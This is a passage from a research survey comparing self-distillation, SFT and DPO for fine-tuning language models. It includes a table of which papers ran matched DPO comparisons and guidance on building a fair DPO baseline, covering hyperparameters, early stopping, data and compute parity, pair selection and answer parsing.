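In their experiments, self-distillation was more accurate than SFT on new skills and on facts from after the training cutoff, and it caused less forgetting. With self-distillation, one model learned three skills in succession and retained the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with SFT lost much of each skill when training on the next began. The teacher's answers were closer to the original model's (KL divergence of 0.68) than an SFT model's were (1.26), which may explain why the student forgot less.

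Self-distillation did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters and took about four times as long to train. *Denser ≠ Better* also found its signal fragile. The method can't teach a fact that the teacher can't obtain from the prompt.

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly compare self-distillation with SFT, so their results do not establish how much better self-distillation is than DPO with the same information. Gu and colleagues tried something similar with DPO by giving the model a document only when it wrote the chosen answers, and the model's factual accuracy fell. But they used different models and tests, so a direct comparison is still needed.

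Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a related method from 2026, is not a form of DPO despite the similar name. It trains a model to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes feedback, and it uses no preference pairs, so SDPO results are not evidence about DPO.

### Which papers made a fair comparison

| Method | Role of DPO | Matched comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Rival with GPT-4 preference data | No, the training data differed |
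| DNPO | SPIN, a rival with the same loss | No, only DNPO had GPT-4o-mini's labels |
| Multiagent finetuning | None | No DPO run |
| HSIR | Rival and training step | Largely, with the same loss and a fixed sampling budget |
| ConSelf | Rival and training step | Largely, with the same candidate programs |
| ExPO | Training step | Yes for the source of chosen answers, but not for DPO against another method |
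| G-Zero | Training step | No test against SFT on the same answers |
| ALAS | Final stage | Ablation without a published figure |
| On-policy self-distillation | Not the main rival | The main comparison is with SFT |

In the two closest comparisons, HSIR and ConSelf, the ordinary DPO baseline did poorly on the pairs it was trained on, while the same or nearly the same loss did well on better pairs. These results are good evidence for selecting data carefully, but they do little to show that DPO itself is weak.

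### What a fair DPO baseline needs

DPO needs its own search over the learning rate and β. Using the same settings for every method doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the best values for a new method may not suit DPO. DNPO, HSIR and ConSelf all set β to 0.1, the original default, and ConSelf uses one learning rate for every method. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's learning-rate sweep, the best score of standard DPO varied by almost 4 points. A length-normalised loss also needs a different β.

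Early stopping matters because longer training can undo a gain. Zhong and colleagues' 7B model scored 64.3% on MedQA after one round of IRPO and 60.6% after three. Reporting only the last round would show a 2-point loss relative to SFT instead of a 2-point gain. Researchers should use separate validation questions to choose the stopping point, and should allow early stopping equally for every method.

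The starting model should follow instructions and already produce some correct answers, so that DPO can plausibly improve it. Each method should start from the same checkpoint. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, every method should first be given the same text containing it.

For the data to be equal, DPO should have the same number of pairs and, if a strong judge labels the new method's answers, those labels too. The compute counted for each method should include generating and filtering answers, training every copy of the model, and any extra attempts or debates at test time. The comparison also needs a control trained with further SFT on the chosen answers.

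The chosen and rejected answers in each pair should differ in the quality that the test measures. Random pairs of the model's own answers are a weak choice when many labels are wrong or when most rejected answers are factually correct, as in the QuALITY experiment. Researchers can check a sample of the pairs against known answers before training, as Zhang and colleagues did for their analysis. The delta learning results also support choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality, even when neither answer is excellent.

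Finally, scoring has to separate content from format. In an August 2026 evaluation, a strict parser, which accepts answers only in a fixed form, failed on 13.2% of a DPO model's answers, while a semantic parser, which looks for the answer's meaning, failed on 0.5%. If 60% of the model's answers were correct and the failures were spread evenly, its measured accuracy would be about 52% with the strict parser and just under 60% with the semantic one. This gap of nearly 8 points is larger than most of the gains in these papers. Reporting both scores, along with the share of answers that could not be parsed, would show whether a method taught the model more or only made its answers easier to parse.
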